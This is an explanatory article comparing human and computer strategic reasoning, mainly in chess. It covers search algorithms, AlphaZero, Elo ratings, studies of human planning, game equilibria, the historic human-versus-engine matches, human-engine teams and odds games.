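# Human and machine advantages in strategic reasoning against a capable adversary

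## How people and programs choose moves against an opponent

Strategic reasoning means choosing actions when the result also depends on what an opponent does. Chess players, poker players and military planners all do it. Most of what researchers know about how people and programs compare at this comes from games, which have fixed rules, a definite result and an opponent who wants the opposite outcome. Chess has the longest record, and Charles Babbage, Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and John von Neumann all worked on machines or methods to play it.

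Programs now play chess, Go and several other games better than any person. Many people argue that programs win by calculation, and that people keep an advantage in creativity and flexible thinking, which might matter more in a conflict less orderly than a board game. Judging this argument requires knowing how people and programs choose moves and having a testable definition of "creative". A capable adversary here is one that pursues its own goal, models the other side and adapts to what it does.

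### Game trees and minimax

When two players take turns and hide nothing from each other, the possible continuations form a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move or reply is a branch to a new position. Suppose White can play A or B, Black has two replies to each, and the four resulting positions have the following values for White.

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Worth of the move |
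|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |

White should play A, even though the highest value in the table, 9, can only be reached through B. After B, Black can choose the reply that leaves White with 2, whereas after A Black can do no better than hold White to 3. Minimax applies this reasoning to the whole tree. Working back to the root, it gives each position the highest of the values below it if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is. Here the root's value is max(min(3, 5), min(2, 9)) = 3, which comes from A. The rule assumes that Black will choose the best reply, so B might score more against a Black who often errs.

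Nobody can follow a chess tree to its end. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three by each side) gives 30⁶, or about 729 million, end points. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the work without changing the answer. In the table, once the program has found that A is worth 3 and that one reply to B holds White to 2, it can drop B, because Black's other reply cannot raise B's value above 2. In the best case, when the program always tries the strongest moves first, the number of end points falls to roughly the square root, which is tens of thousands in this example. Programmers therefore work hard to guess the right order, for instance by using a shallow search to sort the moves for a deeper one.

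When the search reaches its depth limit, an evaluation function scores the position without playing the game to the end. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the function that Stockfish, an open-source chess program, used in 2016. It added up handwritten features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight: v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … . Such a sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so the program first played out pending captures and checks. It also used risky shortcuts to save time, such as null-move pruning, which abandoned a line if the side to move stood well enough even after passing, on the assumption that a real move is always better than a pass.

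Brute-force search means choosing a move by examining very many continuations, with little selection among them. People often use the term for all game-playing programs. It fits IBM's Deep Blue best, which examined an average of 200 million positions a second according to a talk at the Hot Chips conference. But it describes even Deep Blue only loosely, because Deep Blue shared most of the selective search methods that Silver and colleagues list for Stockfish. The term fits programs that learned their own evaluations much less well.

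### Learned judgement and self-play

AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, evaluates positions with a neural network instead of a handwritten function. The network takes a position s and returns (p, v) = f(s). The policy p gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth examining. The value v estimates the result of the game from that position, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

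These two outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the moves that have looked best so far. The search runs many simulations, each starting at the current position and moving down the tree. At each step, the simulation selects a move that combines few earlier visits, a high policy probability and a high average value. When it reaches a position at the edge of the tree, the network scores that position, and the score updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. "Visits", or "nodes", also means the total number of positions a search examines before the program plays, which is a convenient measure of how much computation the program does.

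AlphaZero searches fewer positions than alpha-beta and also combines their evaluations differently. Alpha-beta takes the maximum or minimum value at every level, so one badly misjudged position can change the evaluation at the root. AlphaZero averages over a subtree, and Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors then tend to cancel. However, a single crushing reply among many harmless ones has little effect on the average until the search has visited it often.

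The network learns by self-play, that is, from games against copies of itself. It begins with random weights and the rules. After each game the training procedure adjusts the weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result and π is the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The squared term pulls the value towards real results. The term with the logarithm pulls the policy towards the moves that the search preferred, and the remaining term keeps the weights small. Search improves on the network's first guess, the network learns to guess what the search found, and the next search starts from a better guess. In chess this took about nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating them.

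*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and so examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Silver and colleagues call this selective search arguably more humanlike, an idea they trace to Shannon.

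The two designs have since become less distinct. In 2020, the Stockfish team added a small, fast neural network to version 12 to supply the values that alpha-beta search compares. According to the Stockfish release notes, version 18, from 2026, can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. For version 19, the developers trained the evaluation on hundreds of billions of positions, which they had rescored with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on AlphaZero's method. The strongest engine today thus searches more positions a second than Deep Blue did and evaluates them with a trained network.

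### Measuring strength

Chess players and programmers compare strength by Elo rating, a number for each player from which one calculates the expected score between any two. With a win counting 1 and a draw ½, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player's expected score per game is 0.5 against an opponent with an equal rating. It rises to 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 0.91, with a lead of 400 points, and to 0.997 with a lead of 1,000, at which the weaker player can expect about one point in 317 games. AlphaZero's score of 57.5 per cent against Stockfish corresponds to a lead of about 52 points, although frequent draws between strong players compress rating differences.

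Comparing a program's ratings with and without search shows how much of its strength comes from search and how much from judgement. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included both versions of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. AlphaZero reached a rating of 1992 using only its value network, which scores the position after each legal move once, and 2470 with 400 simulations a move. Leela's ratings were 2418 and 2858. Search therefore added 440 to 480 points, enough to score about 93 per cent against the same program without it.

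Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to predict how Stockfish would score each move. It plays without explicit search, yet it reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. Stockfish had done most of the calculation beforehand, spending the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor thread to produce the 15.3 billion move evaluations in the training data. The network was still weaker than Stockfish, and its rating was only 2299 against other programs. An Elo rating describes results within one pool of opponents, so a rating from one pool is a poor guide to results in another.

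### How people choose moves

People examine far fewer positions than programs do. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, put a human grandmaster's search at hundreds of positions per decision, AlphaZero's at tens of thousands and the leading engines' at tens of millions, though they give no source for the human figure. Whatever the exact number, a person who can compete while examining so few positions must be very good at choosing which ones to examine.

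Since Adriaan de Groot's 1946 study of chess players, psychologists have argued about what experts do better. One camp stresses pattern recognition, arguing that strong players see familiar arrangements of pieces and know what they are worth. Experimenters often measure this by asking players to reconstruct a position from memory, and William Chase and Herbert Simon made a much-cited contribution to this research in 1973. The other camp holds that experts search more moves ahead. It is hard to settle the debate using chess because nobody has a good model of how an individual player picks moves.

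van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game instead. Two players take turns to place pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is easy to learn but has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions, so nobody can memorise it. The researchers fitted a model to each player's moves. It scores a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a line with a gap, and then builds a small tree, always extending the line that currently looks best. It prunes moves with low scores, and it sometimes overlooks a feature altogether, as people do. The model predicted about 41 per cent of the moves of players it had fitted, far above chance, and the squares that it searched resembled the squares at which players looked.

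Thirty people then played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their strength rose by about 90 Elo points, enough to score 63 per cent against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The laboratory players did not get better at judging positions, but 1,000 users of a mobile version, who started with poorer judgement, did. Better players were also better at reconstructing from memory specifically the features that the model uses. The researchers suggest that sharper perception lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time and so plan further, which would mean that the two camps are describing parts of one process.

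How the gain is divided depends on the model, and some of its estimates should be treated with caution. It put planning depth at four to six moves, more than players reported, and that estimate drops when the model is allowed to stop searching once its choice has settled. When the time limit per move rose from 5 to 20 seconds, players planned deeper but missed more features, and they played no better. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, welcome the evidence for deeper search but note that the game is relatively simple. Van Opheusden and colleagues also expect knowledge of subtle features to matter more in chess.

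How far people look ahead also depends on the task. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people worked on puzzles without an opponent, and their first plans were about as deep as the puzzle required, from one step to eight. People seem to hardly plan at all when a game is new to them. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave more than 1,000 people a selection from 121 board games, nearly all new to the players. A model that looks only one move ahead captured how newcomers generally played. It scores each move by how much it advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's, then chooses with some randomness.

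The same model, after simulating about six games, also reproduced people's estimates of who would win before anyone had played. It explained 81 per cent of the variation between games, about as much as the noise in the answers allows. A model with deeper search explained 65 per cent and evaluated some 500 times as many board positions. People's estimates also tracked the theoretically correct result reasonably well in the 78 games for which the researchers could compute one. This is good evidence that people can gain a useful understanding of an unfamiliar game almost at once and with little effort. But all the games were relatives of noughts and crosses, and the newcomers played each other, so the results don't show whether a quick grasp of the rules would beat a strong opponent.

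### Creativity as a testable claim

In a contest, a plan is creative against a given opponent if it succeeds and the opponent's procedure for choosing moves overlooked or misjudged it. This narrower definition works better for a contest than defining creativity as inspiration or the feeling of having an idea, which can't be compared using match results.

Researchers can check almost directly whether a program overlooked an opponent's key move or misjudged it. They run the program at its match settings from the position just before the plan began, then read how many visits the move received and what value the program gave it. Few visits mean that the search overlooked the move, while many visits and a wrong value mean that it examined the move but misjudged it. A much longer search, or the rest of the game, shows whether the plan was sound. A surprising move that loses does not count as a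 sound plan. There is less evidence of what a person considered, although eye movements and spoken commentary provide some.

Engines make both kinds of error. Null-move pruning can go wrong in zugzwang, where every available move harms the side that has to make it, so programmers add rules to switch it off when zugzwang seems likely. Engines misjudge positions more often when there is nothing concrete to calculate. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who studied thousands of AlphaZero's games, found that traditional engines could play aimlessly in such positions. According to its release notes, Stockfish 18 is much better at evaluating fortresses, positions in which the weaker side cannot win but has a barrier that the stronger side cannot break. Earlier versions evidently had a weakness that an inventive defender could exploit, and the developers have since partly fixed it.

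Programs can also be creative under this definition. Human players prune their searches too, and van Opheusden and colleagues point out that a pruned search may miss a winning sequence. The Go champion Lee Sedol had thought of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as a machine that calculated probabilities, but he called it creative after it played its 37th move in their second game in 2016. His surprise suggests that he had either not considered the move or rated it low, as the definition requires. AlphaZero's tendency to give up pieces for an advantage that appears only much later may also qualify, with Stockfish as the side that misjudges.

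### Equilibrium and exploitation

Minimax selects the move that is safest against a perfect opponent. Many contests have no single safe move, because the players choose at the same time or hide information. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a player who chooses each option at random a third of the time has an expected score of 0, whatever the opponent does. If both play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes it an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an expected score of at least the value of the game, which is 0 here. Poker programs approximate such a strategy by regret minimization, a method that shifts play towards choices that would have done better in the past.

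Suppose an opponent chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a game. Always playing rock gains 0 on average, and always playing scissors loses 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that does best against this opponent. The opponent's exploitability is the amount a best response gains above the value of the game, which here is 0.25.

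In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches to paper every time becomes an easy target too, because an opponent who notices will play scissors and win every game. Some strategies compromise between exploiting an opponent's habits and being hard to exploit.

| Strategy | Gain against the rock-heavy player | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Rock ⅓, paper ½, scissors ⅙ | 0.083 | 0.167 |
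| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

A player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose in the long run but wins less than possible against weak opponents. A player who exploits those opponents' mistakes wins more, but takes a risk that depends on how fast the other side adapts and is large against a capable adversary.

Rock-paper-scissors also shows a limit of the Elo scale. If one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, each beats one of the others and loses to the other, a pattern called non-transitivity. All three would end up with the same rating, and the formula would predict an even score in each pairing, even though one side always wins. A high rating therefore does not prove low exploitability. Chess has an equilibrium strategy, which experts believe leads to a draw, but no program can compute it. Every engine is therefore an approximation that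 may have weaknesses. Self-play may not expose them, because the engine trains against a copy of itself that shares them. Researchers can look for them by training an adversarial policy, a strategy trained to beat one particular opponent that may play badly against others.

### Three ways of winning

A winner may have reasoned better than the opponent, finding stronger moves from an equal start with similar time and information. Such a winner would probably find stronger moves against other competent opponents too. The winner may instead have exploited a flaw in this opponent's procedure that a different opponent would not share and that a repair would remove. Or the winner may have started with more resources, such as extra pieces, time, computing power, soldiers or money.

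A creative plan reflects better reasoning about the position if it holds up against the best reply. If it works only because a program's pruning rule skips one move, it is a trap that exploits the program, and it will stop working once a programmer changes the rule. Deep Blue's engineers expected opponents to look for such traps. They wanted a machine with very few weaknesses, all of them hard to exploit, and the Hot Chips slides show that they left room for more hardware in case new weaknesses appeared.

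Differences in resources are easier to recognise than flaws but often hard to equalise. In their match, AlphaZero and Stockfish each had 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four of Google's chips, which Stockfish cannot use. The extra hardware could explain part of AlphaZero's margin, but AlphaZero also won the games in which it had only a tenth of the thinking time, which weakens that explanation.

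## Chess on equal terms

Chess programs lost to strong players for decades before they began to win. In June 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion later that year, played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and beat all of them. In 1989 he won both games of a match against Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor.

Ordinary masters lost their advantage first. At the yearly Aegon tournament in The Hague, which paired equal numbers of people and programs, the people won by 84 points to 60 in 1992, tied in 1994 and lost by 132 to 155 in 1995. The programs won again in 1997, narrowly, but Yona Kosashvili beat all six of his computer opponents. The best players kept their advantage even longer, as their main matches show.

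| Year | Match | Score, human first |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Kasparov – Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| 1997 | Kasparov – Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| 2002 | Kramnik – Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Kasparov – Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| 2003 | Kasparov – X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2005 | Adams – Hydra | ½–5½ |
| 2006 | Kramnik – Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Deep Blue won the first game of the 1996 match in Philadelphia, becoming the first program to beat a reigning champion at normal tournament speed. Kasparov then won three games and drew two. In the last game he closed the position and slowly moved his pieces to better squares while Deep Blue made moves that achieved nothing. By the end its pieces were crammed into one corner and it could do little except move its king back and forth.

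IBM's engineers returned in May 1997 with a machine that had 480 chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Kasparov examined about two a second, according to *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001). At three minutes a move, the machine could examine 36 billion positions and Kasparov about 360. The engineers had also worked on the machine's judgement. The aims listed in the Hot Chips slides include an evaluation term for every idea in the chess books and for every known weakness of computers. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth.

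The second game started the dispute over the match. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win two pawns, which would have given Kasparov strong counterplay, and played a quiet bishop move instead. Kasparov and many others thought this too sophisticated for a computer, and he alleged that a grandmaster had intervened. IBM replied that its staff had changed the program only between games, as the rules allowed. The company refused to hand over the machine's logs at first but later published them. It also turned down a rematch and dismantled Deep Blue. Nobody has produced evidence of cheating, and later programs routinely play such moves.

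Kasparov's complaint about preparation has more substance. IBM's team could study hundreds of his games, while he saw none of Deep Blue's recent ones. To exploit a particular program's flaws, a player needs to know what they are, and between games the team could fix any flaw he found.

The margin was also thin. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that, according to later analysis, he could have drawn by perpetual check. If he had done so and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

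He had also tried anti-computer tactics, which target the typical weaknesses of programs but might be poor against a person. In the third game he opened with an odd pawn move to take Deep Blue out of its opening book, the prepared moves that a program plays without calculating. He only drew, and he wrote afterwards that this way of playing did not suit him either. In the sixth game he made an early mistake, and Deep Blue gave up a knight for a winning attack. Deep Blue's team had prepared this sacrifice, the boldest move of the deciding game. As the American grandmaster Yasser Seirawan pointed out, the machine "was told to sacrifice a Knight".

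### The horizon effect

Anti-computer tactics mainly exploited the horizon effect. A program that stops its search after a certain number of half-moves (single turns by one player) can account for later events only through its evaluation function. Suppose the program searches 10 half-moves ahead, and its opponent has begun a plan that will win a pawn in 16. In every line the program examines, the pawn is still there at the end. Unless the evaluation function has a term for this kind of danger, moves that would stop the plan score no better than moves that ignore it, and the program chooses between them on small, irrelevant differences. The search reaches the loss only six half-moves later, when it may be too late to organise a defence.

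The same limit can make a program throw material away. Say it looks 6 half-moves ahead and sees that the opponent will capture its trapped bishop on the sixth. It can offer a pawn that the opponent must take, which uses up two half-moves and delays the loss of the bishop to the eighth, outside the search. Counting a pawn as 1 and a bishop as 3, the program compares −3 with −1 and gives up the pawn. On its next turn, the loss of the bishop is again six half-moves away, and the same comparison favours giving up another pawn, though the program will still lose the bishop. Engines play out pending captures before scoring a position, but this only helps if the loss is already under way when the search stops.

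Faster hardware increases search depth slowly. With 30 legal moves and ideal alpha-beta pruning, each extra half-move multiplies the work by √30, or about 5.5. The Indian news site Rediff gave Deep Fritz's speed in 2002 as 3.5 million moves a second, so Deep Blue was about 57 times as fast. With the same search method, that factor adds only log 57 / log 5.5 ≈ 2.4 half-moves, while a slow plan in a blocked position can easily take 20.

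This explains why quiet play worked. A short trap is useless against a program that checks every reply for the next few moves. But when the pawns are locked together and there is little to capture, a player can spend ten moves bringing a king or a knight to a better square, and the benefit lies beyond the program's search depth for most of that time. People don't have to calculate such a plan move by move because they know from experience which squares matter and can work towards them.

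### Kramnik against Deep Fritz

Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the title from Kasparov in 2000, played eight games against Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. His conditions were much better than Kasparov's had been. The programmers froze the code beforehand and gave him a copy to practise with for several months. If a game went past move 56, he could adjourn it overnight and analyse the position with his copy. Grandmaster Karsten Mueller (2002), in *(1) Deep Fritz (2741)*, expected Kramnik to aim for closed positions, which Mueller considered very difficult for a computer to understand.

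Kramnik exchanged queens early in each of the first three games. In the second, Fritz returned a bishop to its starting square on its twelfth move. *Kramnik Squeezes the Machine to Win Game 2* (2002), published by ChessBase, which sold Fritz, explains that the program had calculated that Kramnik would retreat his knight and both sides would then repeat their moves and draw. Kramnik had no reason to retreat. He had gained time without giving anything up, and he kept his better pawns and more active pieces for the rest of the game.

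Kramnik still had to work hard for the win. On move 27 Fritz gave a bishop check that began a series of tactics he had not imagined, and he later said he was "completely shocked". After a long think he found a line that kept his advantage. His king and rook then became so active that Fritz's pieces could only defend, and Fritz's team resigned in a lost king-and-pawn ending. Nigel Short, who was commentating, thought they should have played on because Kramnik still had several long lines to calculate.

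Fritz's early error was one of judgement, which the horizon effect only partly explains. No search of that period would have shown that the bishop retreat lost anything concrete, but a beginner would have rejected it without calculating, because it wastes time. In the terms used earlier for creativity, Fritz had examined Kramnik's plan and misjudged it.

The queen exchanges are more puzzling, because fewer pieces mean fewer legal moves, which lets the program search deeper. They probably helped Kramnik by removing most of the sudden tactics that a person might miss, while advantages that build slowly remained beyond the depth of the search. According to ChessBase's *Kramnik Fights Back to Win Game 3, Leads 2.5-0.5* (2002), Kramnik stood worse after the opening of the third game, but he outplayed Fritz in a queenless position with a rigid pawn structure. Rediff reported that Kramnik knew he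 was winning once Fritz weakened its own pawns on move 19.

Fritz could not adapt because its code was frozen, but its team could choose openings. After Fritz drew the fourth game, the programmer Frans Morsch said the team now knew to avoid both closed positions and queen exchanges, according to ChessBase's *Fritz Tries a New Twist and Earns a Draw in Game 4*. In the fifth game, Kramnik was defending a worse position that he could have held. He rejected a queen move as bad, then came back to it, forgot why he had rejected it and played it, which lost a piece at once. ChessBase's *SHOCKER! Iceman Kramnik loses game 5* (2002) reports that he still had 15 minutes for six moves.

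In the sixth game the team got the position it wanted, with the queens and most of the other pieces still on the board. Kramnik had the better position and could have played for a small advantage. Instead, after thinking for 42 minutes on move 17, he chose a line that gave up a knight on move 19 to drag the black king into the open. He checked the king on each of the next four turns, and Fritz gave up a rook for a bishop to slow the attack. Kramnik planned a queen check on move 27, followed by a pawn advance that he believed would win. Just before the check, he noticed that Fritz could answer the pawn advance with a bishop move to the edge of the board that stopped the attack and won for Black. Fritz's search had found this reply many moves earlier. Kramnik had to change his plan with 15 minutes left on his clock, and he resigned on move 34. ChessBase's *Deep Fritz wins game six to equalise*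 (2002) gives the moves.

The attack suited the program because seven of the eight moves Kramnik had planned from the 20th to the 27th were checks. A check leaves only a few legal replies, so a program can search very far ahead. Kramnik had to look equally far ahead while choosing which replies to consider, and he missed an important one that looked absurd.

However, the sacrifice may not have been a losing move. In ChessBase's *Did Mig find a draw for Kramnik in game six?* (2002), the journalist Mig Greengard analysed the final position and found that White could very probably draw with two rooks against a queen, a knight and a passed pawn, because the black king had no shelter. By resigning, Kramnik therefore probably gave up half a point and victory in the match. Even so, the sacrifice was not a successful creative plan, since Fritz had found the critical reply and evaluated it correctly.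 The last two games were draws.

### The end of equal matches

Kasparov drew both of his 2003 matches against computers. In the fifth game against Deep Junior, the program surprised him with a new move on move nine and a piece sacrifice on move ten. He did not want to work out the consequences at the board, so he forced a draw by repetition, according to *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3*, published by FIDE, the international chess federation. In the final game he reached a decent position but offered a draw because he was afraid of blundering. Against X3D Fritz he lost one game to a single blunder and won the next so easily that ChessBase wondered how people could ever lose to computers.

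Programs then quickly pulled ahead. In Bilbao in 2004, three programs beat a team of three grandmasters by 8½ to 3½. The only human win came from Sergey Karjakin, the youngest and lowest-rated of the three. In 2005 Hydra, a machine with 64 processors, scored 5½ out of 6 against Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world. Later that year, the programs won the team event again, by 8 to 4 against three former world champions. Ruslan Ponomariov's victory over Fritz in that event, on 21 November, is the last known win by a person against a leading program under normal tournament conditions.

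Kramnik met a new version of Deep Fritz in Bonn in late 2006. The program examined eight million positions a second on a computer with two ordinary Intel processors. Kramnik again had a copy to practise with, and during the games he could see the program's opening book on a screen for as long as the program was playing from it. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) records that the machine won 4–2, with two wins and four draws.

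The play was closer than that score. Kramnik missed chances to win the first and fifth games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, and he lost the second by overlooking a checkmate in one move in an even position. With a draw there, he would have gone into the last game level. Instead he needed a win, chose an aggressive opening and lost. In 2006 a champion could still reach good positions by quiet play, but he could not go six long games without a serious oversight. That counts as a reasoning advantage for the machine. People have lapses of attention even in much simpler games, as van Opheusden and colleagues found, while a program that searches every reply a few moves ahead almost never misses one.

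### How programs closed the gap

Part of the improvement came from searching deeper, and most of the extra depth came from programmers finding better ways to discard unpromising lines. If pruning is good enough that each extra half-move only doubles the work, a machine 57 times as fast can search almost six half-moves deeper instead of two or three.

In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Its results corresponded to a rating of 2898, though this is a rough measure because it comes from ten games against opponents far weaker than Kasparov. The result still shows that by then a program needed much less speed to play well.

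Programmers also improved the evaluation function. At first, like Deep Blue's engineers, they added a term by hand for each weakness that players found. This works only for weaknesses that somebody has noticed and can describe. But a network trained on the results of millions of games can give a low score to a cramped position because such positions tend to lose, even if the loss is 40 half-moves away and no programmer has written a rule about it. Once Stockfish had such a network as well as a very deep search, players had few weaknesses left to exploit with anti-computer tactics like Kramnik's.

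Nobody has measured the present gap directly, because the 2006 match was the last major one without a handicap. Ratings give an estimate. In 2025 computer rating lists put the best engines above 3,500, while the highest rating that any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. For a difference of 618 points the Elo formula gives the person

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(618/400)) ≈ 0.028

or about three points in 100 games, nearly all of them presumably from draws. The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, since engines earn their ratings almost entirely against each other. And the engines are still improving, even in the fortresses that they used to misjudge.

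### People working with engines

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine but makes the final decision. He hoped that combining human planning with machine calculation would produce better chess than either alone. In the first such match, in León in 1998, he and Veselin Topalov tied 3–3. Each had an hour per game and a computer running Fritz 5.

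Freestyle tournaments, which began on the internet a few years later, allowed any combination of people and programs. The best known was a series that paid €132,000 in prizes between 2005 and 2008. Grandmasters with engines entered the first event, but it was won by Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs who were experts in chess software and played under the name ZackS. Their win became the standard example for the claim that a person with a machine beats a machine alone, and the claim soon spread beyond chess. In 2016 Robert Work, the US Deputy Defense Secretary, used the term "centaur warfighting" for teams of people and machines.

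The claim was plausible in 2005. Engines still had the blind spots that Kramnik had exploited three years earlier, and a person who knew them could tell when to distrust the machine. This ability had little to do with skill at chess, which would explain how amateurs could beat grandmasters. But the Hydra machine's entry won as early as the second event in the series.

How much a person can add depends on how often the engine is wrong. Suppose it picks an inferior move in a share e of positions. The person notices and corrects a share d of these errors, but also replaces a share f of the engine's good moves with worse ones. If a correction gains as much on average as a mistaken change loses, the person helps only when

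e·d > (1 − e)·f

If a person catches 40 per cent of an engine's errors and the engine errs in 5 per cent of positions, the person does more harm than good once they spoil more than about one good move in 48. If the engine errs in only one position in a thousand, that limit falls to about one in 2,500. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a person whose judgement stays the same can turn from a help into a hindrance as the engine improves.

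Human-engine teams seem to have lost most of their advantage over engines playing alone. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage left for the teams. Kasparov said in 2017 that a team with the right operator could still outperform the best machines. In that year's Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an engine playing alone came first and the best team with a human member came third. This is the opposite of what Kasparov's claim predicts, though one tournament can't settle the matter and entrants may have had different hardware.

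Correspondence chess is the most favourable setting left for the human partner. Its international federation allows engines, and players have days to think about a move, so they can compare several programs and direct long searches at the lines they find most promising. By 2025, almost all games in its world championship finals were draws. If human judgement still added much to an engine, the players with the best judgement should be winning more often than this. People could still be contributing something that the results don't show, because chess is probably a draw with good play on both sides, and a slight improvement in position may never change the result. But an engine left to run for days would probably draw most of these games too. A person may still gain a little by choosing openings and deciding how to use computing time. At ordinary playing speeds, overruling the engine's move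 is now much more likely to do harm than good.

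## Chess in which the machine starts without a piece

A person scores so little against a top engine on equal terms that the gap between them is hard to measure. Odds games get round this by starting the stronger side without one or more pieces. The handicap at which both sides score 50 per cent shows how much material makes up for the difference in skill. Masters gave such odds to weaker players in the 18th and 19th centuries. In a match against an engine, odds give the person more resources without improving their reasoning, so the result shows how far extra resources can make up for weaker reasoning.

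### Early results

In April 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, then one of the strongest chess engines. Komodo started each game without a knight, Smerdon always had Black, and the time limit was 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. Chess.com's *Man vs. Machine* describes this as the first formal match on record in which a grandmaster took knight odds in rapid chess. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that many experts expected Smerdon to lose heavily. Smerdon won 5–1, although he recalls in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he blundered in the opening of the first game and gave the extra piece back almost immediately.

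Much weaker players can also beat an engine if the handicap is large enough. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing against Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549. The blogger's own rating, roughly converted from online results, was about 1100. Without a handicap, a player with that rating would be expected to score about one point in a million games under the Elo formula.

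| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 9 wins, 1 loss |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins, 2 losses |
| Rook | About 50 | 1 win |
| Knight | A few | No wins |

The method was to avoid serious blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. With the usual values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, each side normally starts with 39 points. Stockfish without its queen has 30, so the person has 30 per cent more. If the two sides then exchange all their knights and bishops, the person has 27 points to Stockfish's 18, or 50 per cent more, although the difference is still 9. Exchanges also make the game simpler, and an engine with only two rooks and some pawns can't set many traps.

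Rook odds were far harder than the point values suggest. An extra rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so titotal was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms in the opening. By the time the rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who worked on Komodo, has since estimated each piece's value as a handicap at the start of the game. Counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1, he values a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. On this scale two bishops are worth 7 and a rook only 4, which fits titotal's results much better than the usual values of 6 and 5.

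An extra piece also helps a strong player more than a weak one. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a player rated 2400 breaks even at knight odds against one rated about 1800, which makes the knight worth 600 rating points. An 1800 player can give a knight to a 1400 player, a 1400 player to an 1100 player, and an 1100 player to a 900 player. Among average eight-year-olds, a knight might be worth only 50 points, because both sides will probably lose several pieces by accident. Kaufman put a knight's value at about 1,000 points near the level of international master, the title below grandmaster.

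### Why ordinary engines give odds badly

Kaufman's estimates suggest that Stockfish should have done better against titotal. A 2400 player can give a knight to an 1800 player, who can give one to a 1400 player, who can give one to an 1100 player. If handicaps add up, which is a crude assumption, a 2400-rated human should break even with an 1100 player at odds of about three knights, or 9 points on Kaufman's scale. Stockfish is more than 1,000 rating points stronger than that human, but it only broke even when it started without its two bishops. Four games are a very small sample, but the queen-odds games suggest the same thing.

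Readers of titotal's post suggested that this happens because Stockfish chooses the move that is best against perfect replies. This is sensible in an equal position, but without a queen, every move loses against perfect replies. The engine then picks the move that loses most slowly or gives up the least, even if that makes the game easy for the person. It may agree to an even exchange that a human master would avoid, or reject a dangerous attack because one difficult defence refutes it. A master who gives odds to a beginner instead sets problems and waits for mistakes.

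In the first section's minimax example, relying on the opponent's mistakes would mean playing move B and hoping that Black misses the good reply. Stockfish has no model of an opponent who makes mistakes. Its developers have also tuned it almost entirely on games that start with equal material, so positions where only one side has a queen are unusual for it.

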